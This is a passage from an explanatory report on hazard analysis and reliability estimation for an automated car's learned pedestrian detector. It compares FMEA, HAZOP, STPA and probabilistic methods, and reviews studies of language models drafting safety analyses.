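- *Inputs spread evenly within each cell.* The method alters pixels at random, but fog and dusk alter them in particular ways. The 31.5 per cent may include many errors on images that no camera would produce.
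- *The model is usually right.* If a cell contains no labelled example, the method takes the model's own majority answer as correct.

The third assumption is the most worrying. A detector that consistently misses people in dark coats at dusk would get a perfect score in every unlabelled cell of such images. This may partly explain why the estimate in the simplest example, 0.49 per cent, is well below the 1.8 per cent error on test data. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong when a model performs very badly in some regions, and they suggest paying people to label those cells.

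They also checked their method against 100,000 random samples on a model that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, and the two estimates agreed. This supports the sampling arithmetic but cannot show that the operational profile is right for a car. So far the method covers only classification, not whether a detector puts an object in the right place, reports it in time or keeps track of it.

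### Starting from a cautious belief

The 3/p rule leaves out what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference lets them start with a belief about the failure rate and update it with the results, but they must assign a probability to every possible rate, and few engineers could defend a full set of probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of that belief and uses the worst case for the rest. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

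Suppose that, before any testing, engineers are 80 per cent confident that the detector misses no more than 1 pedestrian in 100,000. They want to become 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic belief that fits their statement puts the whole 80 per cent at exactly 1 in 100,000. It puts the other 20 per cent just above 1 in 10,000, where the detector is unacceptable but as hard as possible to expose. After n encounters without a miss, their confidence is at least:

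0.8 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ÷ [0.8 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.2 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

This reaches 95 per cent after about 17,300 encounters, compared with 30,000 under the 3/p rule. The saving depends on the starting confidence:

| Starting confidence in 1 in 100,000 or better | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The engineers need some initial confidence that the failure rate is below their target. If they are 80 per cent confident only that it is at most the target of 1 in 10,000, the pessimistic belief gives good and bad detectors almost the same failure rate, with the good ones just within the target and the bad ones just above it. No number of successful encounters can then distinguish them, so the engineers' confidence stays at 80 per cent.

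The method makes conservative assumptions about everything except the starting confidence of 80 per cent, which somebody has to justify. Dong and colleagues propose using their own reliability estimate for this. That would be reasonable for cells that people have labelled, but for the others, the detector's own answers would help justify testing it less.

### Retraining, new surroundings and shared errors

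Every one of these estimates can go out of date. Pan and colleagues say that evidence expires when the model changes and that engineers should retest whatever the change affects. The consequences differ by method:

| Estimate | After retraining | In new surroundings | With two redundant detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test bound | The count starts again from zero | The bound holds only for the old mix of situations | Engineers must run both on the same encounters and count joint misses |
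| Crash record | Old miles describe an old version | The record covers only the places where the cars drove | The record already includes shared errors |
| Cell-by-cell estimate | Engineers must measure the errors in each cell again, but can keep the weights | Engineers must change the weights, and test any cells that are new | Engineers need the rate at which both are wrong in the same cell |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The old record may support the starting belief, but the test starts again | The starting belief and the test both need new support | The starting belief has to be about joint misses |

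The effect of new surroundings can be large even if the original test was perfect. Suppose the detector passes 30,000 encounters, of which 10 per cent are at night, as they are for the commuter. The 3,000 night encounters are too few to rule out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 at night. For the taxi driver, who meets 60 per cent of pedestrians at night, the overall miss rate could therefore be as high as 6 in 10,000, six times the limit the test seemed to establish.

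Waymo was making both kinds of change in July 2026. It was testing its sixth-generation driving system on a new vehicle model and preparing for driverless trips in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Miles driven in Phoenix give some reason to trust the system in Las Vegas, but hardly any to trust it in Denver's snow.

A backup detector adds less protection if it shares the first detector's errors. If each misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. If the two networks were trained on the same images and the second misses a tenth of the people whom the first misses, both miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters, a thousand times as often. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently.

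They also show how to estimate a rate that changes as engineers improve the system. Their data cover disengagements, occasions when a test car left self-driving mode, on California's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019. For each company, they fitted a model in which the expected number of events in a month is the distance driven multiplied by a rate that rises or falls by a constant percentage each month:

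| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Clear improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | No |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove the furthest. Its rate also seems to be falling, but Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the decline from chance once they allowed for the variation in its monthly counts, which was about twice what independent events would produce. A standard analysis, which assumes independence, would come close to confirming the decline. The same kind of clustering would make a 30,000-encounter test weaker evidence than it would be if the encounters were independent.

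These figures are old, and they count disengagements, not crashes. Dangerous behavior is not counted if the car stays in self-driving mode. The case is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about present-day cars.

### Should engineers quantify systematic failures at all?

Touzet and colleagues, writing for the AI-risk organisation SaferAI in December 2025, argue that developers should build detailed scenarios and estimate the likelihood and harm of each, stating the uncertainty and accounting for dependencies. Regulators could compare the results with limits set in advance. In their view, estimates are needed to weigh one risk against another, but they leave out any risk that nobody has described in a scenario. Where measurement isn't feasible, Touzet and colleagues accept ratings such as "likely" or "severe".

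Khlaaf objects that failure rates do not help identify the design problems behind systematic failures, and regards estimating the probability of AI failures as an open problem. The established practice for software is instead to use more rigorous development methods as the danger increases. Leveson and Thomas also distrust likelihood estimates made early in development, and would rely on design constraints.

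A systematic failure does have a frequency, which depends on the operational profile. Khlaaf's point about causes is harder to answer. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that the detector misses people of every kind at about that rate. If wheelchair users make up 1 in 1,000 encounters, it could also mean that the detector misses 1 in 10 of them and almost nobody else. In the second case, the detector has a fault that engineers should fix before release, even if the average rate looks acceptable.

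In practice, no learned detector will always satisfy a constraint to mark every person, and only testing can show how often it fails. Constraints elsewhere in the car can make that failure rate less critical, for example by limiting speed at night so that the car still has room to stop if the detector marks a person late.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Khlaaf's own framework ranks a hazard by multiplying its severity by its probability, but does not specify how to estimate that probability. For the braking car, it would be sensible to measure the miss rate in each important situation, down to the lowest rate that testing can measure, and to rely on design constraints for rarer failures.

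### Which technique needs which number?

| Technique | Number needed | Can testing supply it for the detector? |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | An occurrence score from 1 to 10 | Yes, roughly, because the score needs only an order of magnitude |
| HAZOP | None | Not needed, although an action may set a minimum reliability |
| Event tree | The rate of the initiating event, and each barrier's failure rate given the earlier failures | The first often, the others with difficulty |
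| Fault tree | A probability for each basic event, and for causes that events share | Only for events that are common enough to count |
| Bayesian network | A probability for every combination of a variable's parents | For common combinations, with experts filling in the rest |
| STPA | None to find hazards | Not needed, but violation rates help to decide what to fix first |

Barrier failure rates in an event tree take especially large amounts of data to estimate. To measure how often the radar fails after the detector has missed someone, engineers need a sample of those misses. If the detector misses 1 person in 10,000, collecting 100 misses takes about a million encounters. Engineers can collect them much sooner by staging encounters with dummies half hidden behind parked vans, but the estimated radar failure rate will be accurate only if the staged misses resemble those in traffic.

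## Which technique finds more hazards when several are tried on one system?

Researchers have compared hazard-analysis techniques by applying several of them to the same system. STPA usually finds the most hazards in these trials, but only slightly more than the other techniques, and it is hard to separate the effect of a technique from the skill of the person using it. The trials cover FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and some related methods. They leave out event trees and Bayesian networks, which analysts normally use to study a dangerous event that has already been identified.

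### Two analysts and a collision-avoidance system

The trial closest to the emergency-braking car is in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017). It examined a forward collision avoidance system that detects obstacles with radar, a camera and motion sensors, and estimates the probability of a collision. The system then warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The researchers worked from patents and published descriptions, and they mention no learned component.

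One person carried out each analysis. The STPA analyst had about five years of research experience, and the FMEA analyst had 20 years in industry. Both used the same documents, had no time limit, and estimated that they took roughly the same time. The STPA results came from an earlier study, which the FMEA analyst had not read.

Sulaman and colleagues found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. They report 30 distinct hazards, of which 13 were found by both methods, 8 by FMEA alone and 9 by STPA alone. However, the 13 are FMEA entries, and in two cases a pair of them matches a single, broader STPA hazard. Counted as STPA hazards, the overlap is 11, which leaves 11 that only STPA found and keeps the total at 30.

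The researchers also sorted the hazards by kind, and could put one hazard under several headings. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Kind of hazard | STPA only (11) | FMEA only (8) | Both (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software error | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Error of the whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

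FMEA identified many software errors in this comparison, although some advocates of STPA have written that FMEA cannot do so. STPA found more interaction hazards, as its advocates would expect, but only two more than FMEA.

The individual entries are more informative than the totals. Three of the hazards found only with STPA are forms of needless braking, each caused by a false signal at a different point in the system. The STPA analyst found them by asking what would happen if each signal came too early. Only the FMEA analyst listed a slow operating system and an attacker posing as a measurement device. The causes in the STPA results are more detailed and repeatedly include missing or delayed communication, for example, while many FMEA rows contain little more than "SW defect".

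### Was it the technique or the analyst?

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods complemented each other well. They may be right, but only one analyst used each technique, so we can't tell whether the extra hazards came from a second technique or a second person. The researchers expect different analysts to get different results from the same information, and two people who both used STPA might also have produced lists that only half overlapped.

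The gap in experience could have favored either technique. Twenty years in industry may have lengthened the FMEA list, which would make STPA's comparable result more impressive. Or the STPA analyst may have benefited from having studied the method closely beforehand.

The overlap also depends on how the entries were matched, which the two analysts did themselves. They counted "incorrect input from object detection system" as a hazard that only STPA found and "erroneous radar and camera" as one that only FMEA found, though these look like the same hazard. But they matched a missing signal to apply the brakes with frequent restarts of the system, though the restarts seem to be at most one cause of the missing signal.

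The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, netting twice and counting the fish that turn up in both catches. Of the 30 distinct hazards, STPA found 22, FMEA found 19 (its 21 entries with the two pairs merged) and both found 11. FMEA therefore found half of STPA's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards in the system, there were 38, and 8 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because both analysts will tend to find the hazards that are easier to spot.

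Neither list seems to include the problem the braking car had when a driver pressed the pedal too gently. This system could have the same problem, because it resets itself if the driver responds to the warning in time. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that neither method found human errors because the system involves little human input, but this error would require only a light press on the brake.

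### Twenty-one students and three systems

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, did more to separate the technique from the person. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart at random into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system:

| System | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
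|---|---|---|---|
| Train door control | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Aircraft collision warning | Group A | Group C | Group B |

A particularly able group would therefore have helped all three techniques equally. Before each task, the group had two hours of training. It then had two hours to analyse the system and agree on a list of software safety requirements. For the train, one such requirement might be that the software must never open the doors while the train is moving. These were the average results:

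| Measure | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Both the differences in the share of requirements found and the extra time STPA took were statistically significant. The students rated all three techniques about equally easy to understand and use, but considered STPA more applicable than FMEA to software.

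STPA produced about 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA in about 23 per cent more time, so it also produced slightly more per hour. The STPA groups used nearly all of their 120 minutes and might have found more with a longer limit.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call their first measure "recall", but they use it to mean the share of everything the groups reported, rather than the usual share of everything there was to find. The three averages total 100 per cent, as they would if the researchers had added the three lists together. The figures therefore show which technique produced the longest list, but not how much the lists overlapped or what all three groups missed. A group that split one requirement into two would also have raised its own technique's score and lowered the other two.

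The comparison is based on only nine group reports, three for each technique, written by people with little experience of safety analysis. Beginners may gain more from STPA's prompts than experienced engineers would. The comparison is still better evidence for STPA than the collision-avoidance trial, because its design balanced the groups and the systems.

### A hazard, a cause or a requirement?

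The two trials counted different things, and the choice of what to count can decide the result. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) shows how far the numbers can shift. The study, done at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, analysed a generic system that locates lane markings, compares the car's position with a planned path and corrects the steering.

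The team used HAZOP and STPA to look for hazards of the whole vehicle and merged the results into five, such as the car leaving its lane because the system steers too little. The team then used FMEA and STPA to look for causes, and derived 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones. The team wanted one complete set of requirements, so these totals do not show which technique did better.

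Sulaman and colleagues list 30 hazards, compared with five for Becker and colleagues, mainly because most of the 30 are missing or incorrect signals inside the system. If these were restated as hazards of the whole car, nearly all of them would become "does not brake in time" or "brakes needlessly", and FMEA and STPA would tie at two each. That would hide real differences in the causes each technique found, such as the three false signals. A count is therefore meaningful only if everyone has agreed in advance whether to list hazards, causes or requirements.

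The lane-centring study also concentrated on electrical and electronic failures, so it is weak evidence about functional insufficiencies, such as a working camera that misreads worn lane markings.

Other researchers have compared the techniques on qualities besides the number of hazards found. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied all four to automatic emergency braking. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, studies how everyday variations in performance can combine. For example, slightly late detection and slightly slow brakes might each be harmless alone but cause a collision together. Sun and colleagues assessed the methods with a model of why people accept and use new technology. This helps to show which methods engineers would be willing to adopt, but not which method finds the most hazards.

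In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, in which the analyst asks what would happen if each function of a system were lost or went wrong. They examined each method's process, how it deals with interactions between systems, and the criteria that its safety requirements should meet. They concluded that STPA was the better choice and drew lessons for improving both methods.

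### A robot that holds patients for an X-ray

The robot in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* has two arms that support patients with limited upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold the patient because of the radiation. Thermal sensors track the patient's posture, and force sensors help the arms push gently. The robot is a prototype, so the researchers analysed a diagram of the planned procedure, which has 18 actions and decisions. They used SHARD and STPA for different purposes.

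SHARD has five guide words: "omission", "commission" (doing something when it isn't called for), "early", "late" and "value" (wrong data or, for example, too much force). Applying them to 18 steps gives 90 combinations, of which the researchers kept 77. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts contributed to this part. For example, applying "early" to the X-ray gives an exposure before the patient and the arms are still. The image may then be poor, in which case the patient needs a second dose of radiation.

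The researchers applied STPA only to human actions. They identified 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients, and seven common errors that could occur at any step, such as trusting the automation too much. For example, a radiographer might approve a movement without checking its safety margins, or a patient startled by the robot might move unexpectedly.

The team had started with 19 requirements for the robot. It tightened all of them after the two analyses and added eight more. The published tables credit each change to one or both techniques:

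| Credited to | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SHARD alone | 13 | Requests to stop go through a separate, high-priority channel |
| STPA alone | 7 | The robot makes clear whether it or the radiographer decides when to move to the next stage |
| Both | 7 | The X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms |

SHARD covered the whole procedure while STPA covered only the people, so SHARD's count being almost twice as high doesn't show that it is more productive. The researchers also deliberately did not repeat in the STPA the technical faults that SHARD had found. Most of the low overlap therefore comes from how they divided the work, and a different division would have given different numbers.

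The study is more useful for showing what STPA can add after a HAZOP-style analysis. SHARD had already found some human errors, including staff recording an uncomfortable patient as comfortable. STPA distinguished a patient who is too frightened to speak up from a radiographer who ignores signs of distress. The first case calls for an easy way for the patient to signal "stop", and the second for a check that the radiographer cannot skip.

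Engineers also often use learned components for tasks like posture tracking. The SHARD worksheet lists misclassification, poor lighting and a blocked view as reasons for detecting the wrong posture. Neither worksheet lists a cause related to training data. If the robot's posture model is learned, one obvious cause to add is training data with too few wheelchair users, who are among the people the robot is meant to help.

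### Who runs the trials?

Many of the most favourable results for STPA come from people with a stake in it. Sulaman and colleagues observe that the people who introduced STPA or helped to develop it carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. In one example they give, a team including Leveson analysed a procedure that lets aircraft change height over the ocean and derived 19 safety requirements that were absent from both official analyses. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe another comparison, in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and identified hazards that the aviation industry's standard process had omitted.

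Those omissions may be real and important, but a later team has the advantage that it can look for gaps in a finished analysis. A fair comparison would also include anything the official analyses contained that STPA missed.

In a 2014 review for the nuclear industry, *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, Teikari called experience with STPA very positive so far but wanted more of it from independent users. The collision-avoidance trial three years later partly met that request, and the techniques it compared did about equally well. The student experiment is less clearly neutral, because its hypotheses were that STPA would do best and one of the three people who tested the design was developing software for STPA. The students, however, did not know the hypotheses.

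### What would a fair trial on a learned component look like?

The main thing these trials lack is a list of known hazards to check the results against. For the braking car, organisers could create one by planting problems in a working prototype. They could train the pedestrian detector on data that leaves people at bus stops unlabelled and includes hardly any people in dark coats at dusk. They could also set the braking software's confidence limit to suit an older version of the detector, and run the detector and the radar software on one overloaded processor.

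The choice of problems could easily favour one technique. Mismatched confidence limits suit STPA, for example, while missing training images suit an FMEA of the development process. One solution is to ask advocates of each technique to contribute the same number of problems, without telling the teams what the problems are.

The organisers would then randomly assign experienced analysts to teams and give every team the same documents and the same amount of time. Some teams should use no technique. The student experiment had no such group, so nobody knows how many requirements seven students would have found by just talking for two hours.

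Judges who did not know which technique each team used would rewrite the entries in a common form and merge the duplicates. They would then count how many of the planted problems each team found.

Teams would also predict problems that nobody had planted, and a learned component makes this part of the trial easier. Suppose a team predicts that the detector misses people pushing prams. Engineers can run the detector on several hundred pairs of images that differ only in whether the person has a pram. If it misses clearly more people with prams, the team has found a real weakness. If not, the prediction is a false alarm. The *CV-HAZOP* researchers tested their list of visual difficulties in a similar way. Sulaman and colleagues define an effective method as one that finds many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones, and this test would measure both.

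The main difficulty would be the number of teams needed. Suppose there are 30 planted problems, and teams using the same technique typically differ from their average by about 4. If one technique finds 6 more problems than another on average, the organisers need about 8 teams per technique for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Comparing FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and the blank sheet would then take 32 teams, or 96 analysts in teams of three. If the true difference is only 3 problems, each technique needs nearly 30 teams.

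## How much work and documentation does each technique need?

Much of the work on a learned component comes after the first analysis, because the team must revisit its records whenever the manufacturer retrains the model, changes the data or sells the car somewhere new. Language models can now draft the analysis in minutes, but engineers still have to check it.

### What each technique leaves on file

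| Technique | Records | Example of size |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A worksheet with causes, effects, controls, scores, actions, owners and deadlines | 21 hazards for the collision-avoidance system |
| HAZOP | A table of deviations, ideally including those the team dismissed | 2,520 deviations for the mobile factory robot, of which 152 were worth interpreting |
| Event tree | The tree, and a source for every probability | Five end states for the driverless taxi's trip |
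| Bayesian network | The diagram, a probability table for each variable, and a source for every entry | 742 variables and 1,155 arrows for one part of the nuclear plant |
| STPA | Losses, hazards, a control diagram, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, all linked | 35 unsafe human actions for the mammography robot |

Larger analyses don't necessarily take more work. The factory robot's HAZOP took less than half a person-month, while *CV-HAZOP*, with far fewer combinations, took nine experts over a year. For FMEA and STPA, the best timings come from the student experiment, where both took about two hours or less on small systems.

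Figures for hours of work are harder to find for event trees and Bayesian networks. Drawing the diagram probably takes less time than gathering evidence for every probability. Adee and colleagues needed about 20,000 recorded instances to fill the probability tables of a network with only seven variables.

STPA records multiply because each step builds on the one before. The braking car's control structure has six commands. If each produces six unsafe control actions, as the software's "brake" command did, there are 36 in total, and four possible causes for each would make 144 loss scenarios. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes software support partly because of this "extensive artifact generation".

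### What to reopen after retraining

Developers of autonomous vehicles update their software often, and *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (2024) identifies hazard analysis as one of the repeated tasks that slow them down. A team can save time by reopening only the entries that a change affects. For a retrained pedestrian detector with the same inputs and outputs, these are the main ones:

| Technique | Reopen | Usually keep |
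|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Occurrence and detection scores in every detector row; process rows for each step that the engineers repeated | Severity scores; rows for the camera, radar and brakes |
| HAZOP | Every deviation on the link from the detector to the braking software, including dismissed ones | Deviations on other links |
| Event tree | The detector's miss rate and both barrier failure rates | The order of the barriers |
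| Bayesian network | The detector's miss rates for hidden and visible pedestrians | The share of hidden pedestrians; the radar's and driver's tables |
| STPA | Every loss scenario that involves the detector's marks | Losses, hazards, the control diagram and most unsafe control actions |

The event tree needs the most care, because retraining the detector can change the radar's entry even if the radar itself is unchanged. In the original tree, the detector misses 100 people per million encounters, the radar also fails in 10 of those cases, and the driver also fails in 2 of those 10. Suppose retraining halves the misses, but the radar would have braked for all 50 people the detector no longer misses. The radar still fails in 10 cases, which are now 20 per cent of the misses instead of 10. The car still hits 2 people per million, but an engineer who updated only the detector's miss rate would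 report 1.

The Bayesian network avoids this problem if hidden pedestrians are the only link between the barriers. In that case, the team replaces two of the seven probabilities it estimated. But retraining may have introduced a new weakness, such as poor detection of wheelchairs at night, that needs its own variable.

In STPA, the team must re-examine the dusk scenario because the confidence limit of 0.6 suited the old detector. The unsafe control action, failing to brake for a person in the car's path, stays the same.

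Changing the labels has wider effects than retraining on more of the same data. If annotators start marking people at bus stops, the team has to reconsider what the detector is supposed to do, and so what counts as a deviation or a failure. A new operating area can affect any of the records. In a city with trams, for example, the STPA team has to ask whether braking could leave the car on the tracks, and the event-tree analyst needs new failure rates for all three steps.

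After a detector update, reviewing the text of an analysis may take less time than updating the test evidence. At five minutes a row, a team could review the 108 FMEA rows for three failure modes in nine hours. But the new occurrence scores depend on new tests, and supporting a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the miss rate requires 30,000 encounters without a miss. Recording the detector version, dataset and test beside each entry would help engineers find everything that depended on the old version.

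### What machine-learning practitioners thought

Car makers already have people who do FMEA, but many companies that build machine-learning products do not. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about using FMEA and STPA for social and ethical risks, such as a chatbot that treats people from poor neighbourhoods worse. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each technique and ten discussing it, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical procedure for STPA.

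The participants strongly agreed that both FMEA and STPA would add useful structure. Many liked FMEA's ordered steps, and a few said the steps resembled exercises they already did. Participants also liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose, and that it gives a fixed list of four ways a command can be unsafe. One manager thought a control diagram would help limit an analysis that otherwise kept growing.

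Their doubts were partly technical. Some could list the functions of a product or the steps of model development, but not the functions of the model itself. They also doubted that they could name every failure mode. One researcher objected to likelihood scores because nobody could say whether some social harms were 10 or 90 per cent likely. Others thought that STPA's arrows would oversimplify relationships between people. Participants also questioned how either technique would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use.

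The organisational objections were at least as serious. Product teams earn credit for launching products, and a risk assessment can delay a launch. One product manager said the techniques were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person. Participants expected STPA to need more training and more coordination between teams, and wanted evidence that it worked before they tried it. Another researcher had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, as the second step of STPA requires.

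These were first impressions from people without safety-engineering expertise, and the interviews left too little time to discuss loss scenarios properly. Some of their objections do not apply to the braking car, because it has a defined use and two clear losses. But it is also difficult to assign functions to parts of the car's detector model, and a manufacturer that retrains every few months will face the same pressure to launch.

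### Early attempts to automate STPA

If time and expertise are the obstacles, a language model might remove some of both. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried this with ChatGPT on automatic emergency braking and on a system that manages electricity demand. They compared its unsafe control actions with those in published analyses by human experts:

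| How they used ChatGPT | Result against the published analyses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One request for the whole analysis | Missed some of the experts' entries, but added new ones | Low |
| A request for each step, with no review between steps | Found all the experts' entries and added new ones | Medium |
| A request for each step, with experts analysing every answer before the next | Found all the experts' entries and added the most new ones | High |

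The third arrangement did best, but it also used the most expert time. The study had no group of experts who spent the same extra time without ChatGPT, so it can't show how many of the additional entries came from the model. It also stopped before identifying loss scenarios.

A prompt template that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over a plain question. But it produced an average of 1.5 fewer correct answers per command than a general template that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert.

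In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyze a much less dangerous product, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They asked the model to consider everyone the product might affect. It listed a total of 145 losses across 20 groups, and then 1,159 hazards. The hazard step took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With human supervision, the model then merged the hazards into 50.

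The researchers thought they would have missed some hazards without a systematic analysis, including the system recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or dangerous conditions. They also found that nothing in their plan for a monitoring dashboard ensured that anyone would look at it, so they added automatic alerts and made somebody responsible for checking in with the operator every month.

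However, reading 1,159 hazards at one a minute would take 19 hours. GPT-4o also proposed 10 to 15 safeguards for each of the 50 merged hazards, or at least 500 in total, and the researchers explored safeguards for only three of those hazards. They did not compare the results with an expert's analysis, so we don't know which important hazards the model missed.

### A tool that checks its own output

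In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) divide the work of STPA between a language model and ordinary software. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. The software then creates four blank entries for each command, one for each way a command can be unsafe in STPA. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip one unnoticed.

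The tool then runs eight automatic checks for problems such as vague requirements, standards missing from a reference list and claims that the analysis is complete. If errors remain, it won't produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason. It also records which model, settings and system description produced each result. A team could use that record to find analyses that describe an old version of the pedestrian detector.

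The researchers tested five models on emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The longer list may contain more real hazards, more repetition or both. DeepSeek V3 returned cut-off answers for eight entries, and the tool logged them and marked them "not applicable". A reviewer has to notice those labels, because the commands may still be dangerous.

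In another test, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing citations or leaving out a type of unsafe action. Giving the model 21 rules specific to safety analysis raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, and independent safety engineers have not yet scored the analyses. Tetteh and colleagues therefore keep a qualified reviewer in the process.

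Their method guarantees that the table has an entry for every type of unsafe action. The entries may still describe the wrong situations, as they may in a table that people fill in.

### How model-written hazards compare with experts'

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same diagram of industrial pipes and instruments and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. A worksheet can evidently use the right words and still describe accidents that make no sense for the plant. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, where an engineer might prefer a physical one such as a relief valve.

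Two of the four models were GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, both from 2024. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cases from real car projects. All 3,000 cases in their collection concern one malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that nobody asked for. For each of 1,000 test cases, the models received the malfunction and the driving situation and had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then rate the danger. Certified safety engineers supplied the reference answers.

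The models nearly always identified the right people, but their descriptions of the chain of events matched the experts' poorly, with a best score of 0.2 out of 1. Another language model gave these scores, and its scoring agreed closely with engineers' ratings of 180 answers. The models often left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one example, the experts described a downhill road and a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance. That example may be slightly unfair, since the scenario as printed gives the distance but doesn't mention a slope.

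The ratings were worse. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. A fixed table converts these ratings into a grade. The lowest grade, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and grades A to D require increasingly strict safety work. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that counts every grade equally, however rare. A few simple rules based on speed, weather and distance scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

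Models most often misjudged how easily people could avoid the harm. In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 km/h when a pedestrian or cyclist crossed 33 metres ahead. The experts considered the situation easy to control and graded it B, but the model considered it hard to control and graded it D, which would have added unnecessary work. Grading a hazard too low is more dangerous. When given three worked examples, the models gave QM to 14.9 per cent of the cases that experts had graded A, B or C. The share rose to 41 per cent when the models were also told to write out their reasoning first.

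These results are good evidence against letting current models assign the grades on their own. They are weaker evidence about whether models can find hazards, because Wu and colleagues told the models what had gone wrong. A model that described every case perfectly might still fail to identify a hazard such as a confidence limit left over from an old detector.

### Does the paperwork help people think?

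A written analysis lets other people find mistakes, but they can't check a score without the evidence behind it. Suppose an FMEA row gives the missed pedestrian an occurrence score of 2. If the row also cites "version 8, 500 dusk images, no misses", a reviewer can object that 500 images are too few, or that version 9 is now in the car.

The opposing view is that engineers can end up filling in forms instead of analysing hazards. Hong and colleagues found that their analysis soon became unmanageable and warned that, without software support, it could feel like "a bureaucratic paper-heavy compliance activity". Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, adds that two FMEA tables can look identical even if engineers worked out one themselves and merely accepted the other from a model.

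Siddique's concern is that a draft changes what the reviewer looks for. Engineers may adopt the model's categories, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard that only they have noticed. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule. In Siddique's example, an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the problems and a model finds 65 per cent. Siddique assumes that these four effects leave the engineer with about a tenth of their usual ability to find what the model missed:

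- Model first, then engineer: 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1 × 0.85 = 68 per cent
- Engineer first, then model: about 90 per cent, if the model finds some of the remaining problems and the engineer accepts most of them

Siddique chose these values for illustration rather than measuring them, so the size of the drop is speculative. But a smaller drop could still matter. With the same starting figures, reviewing the model's draft beats working alone only if the engineer keeps at least two-thirds of their usual ability. Siddique also cites an experiment with 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

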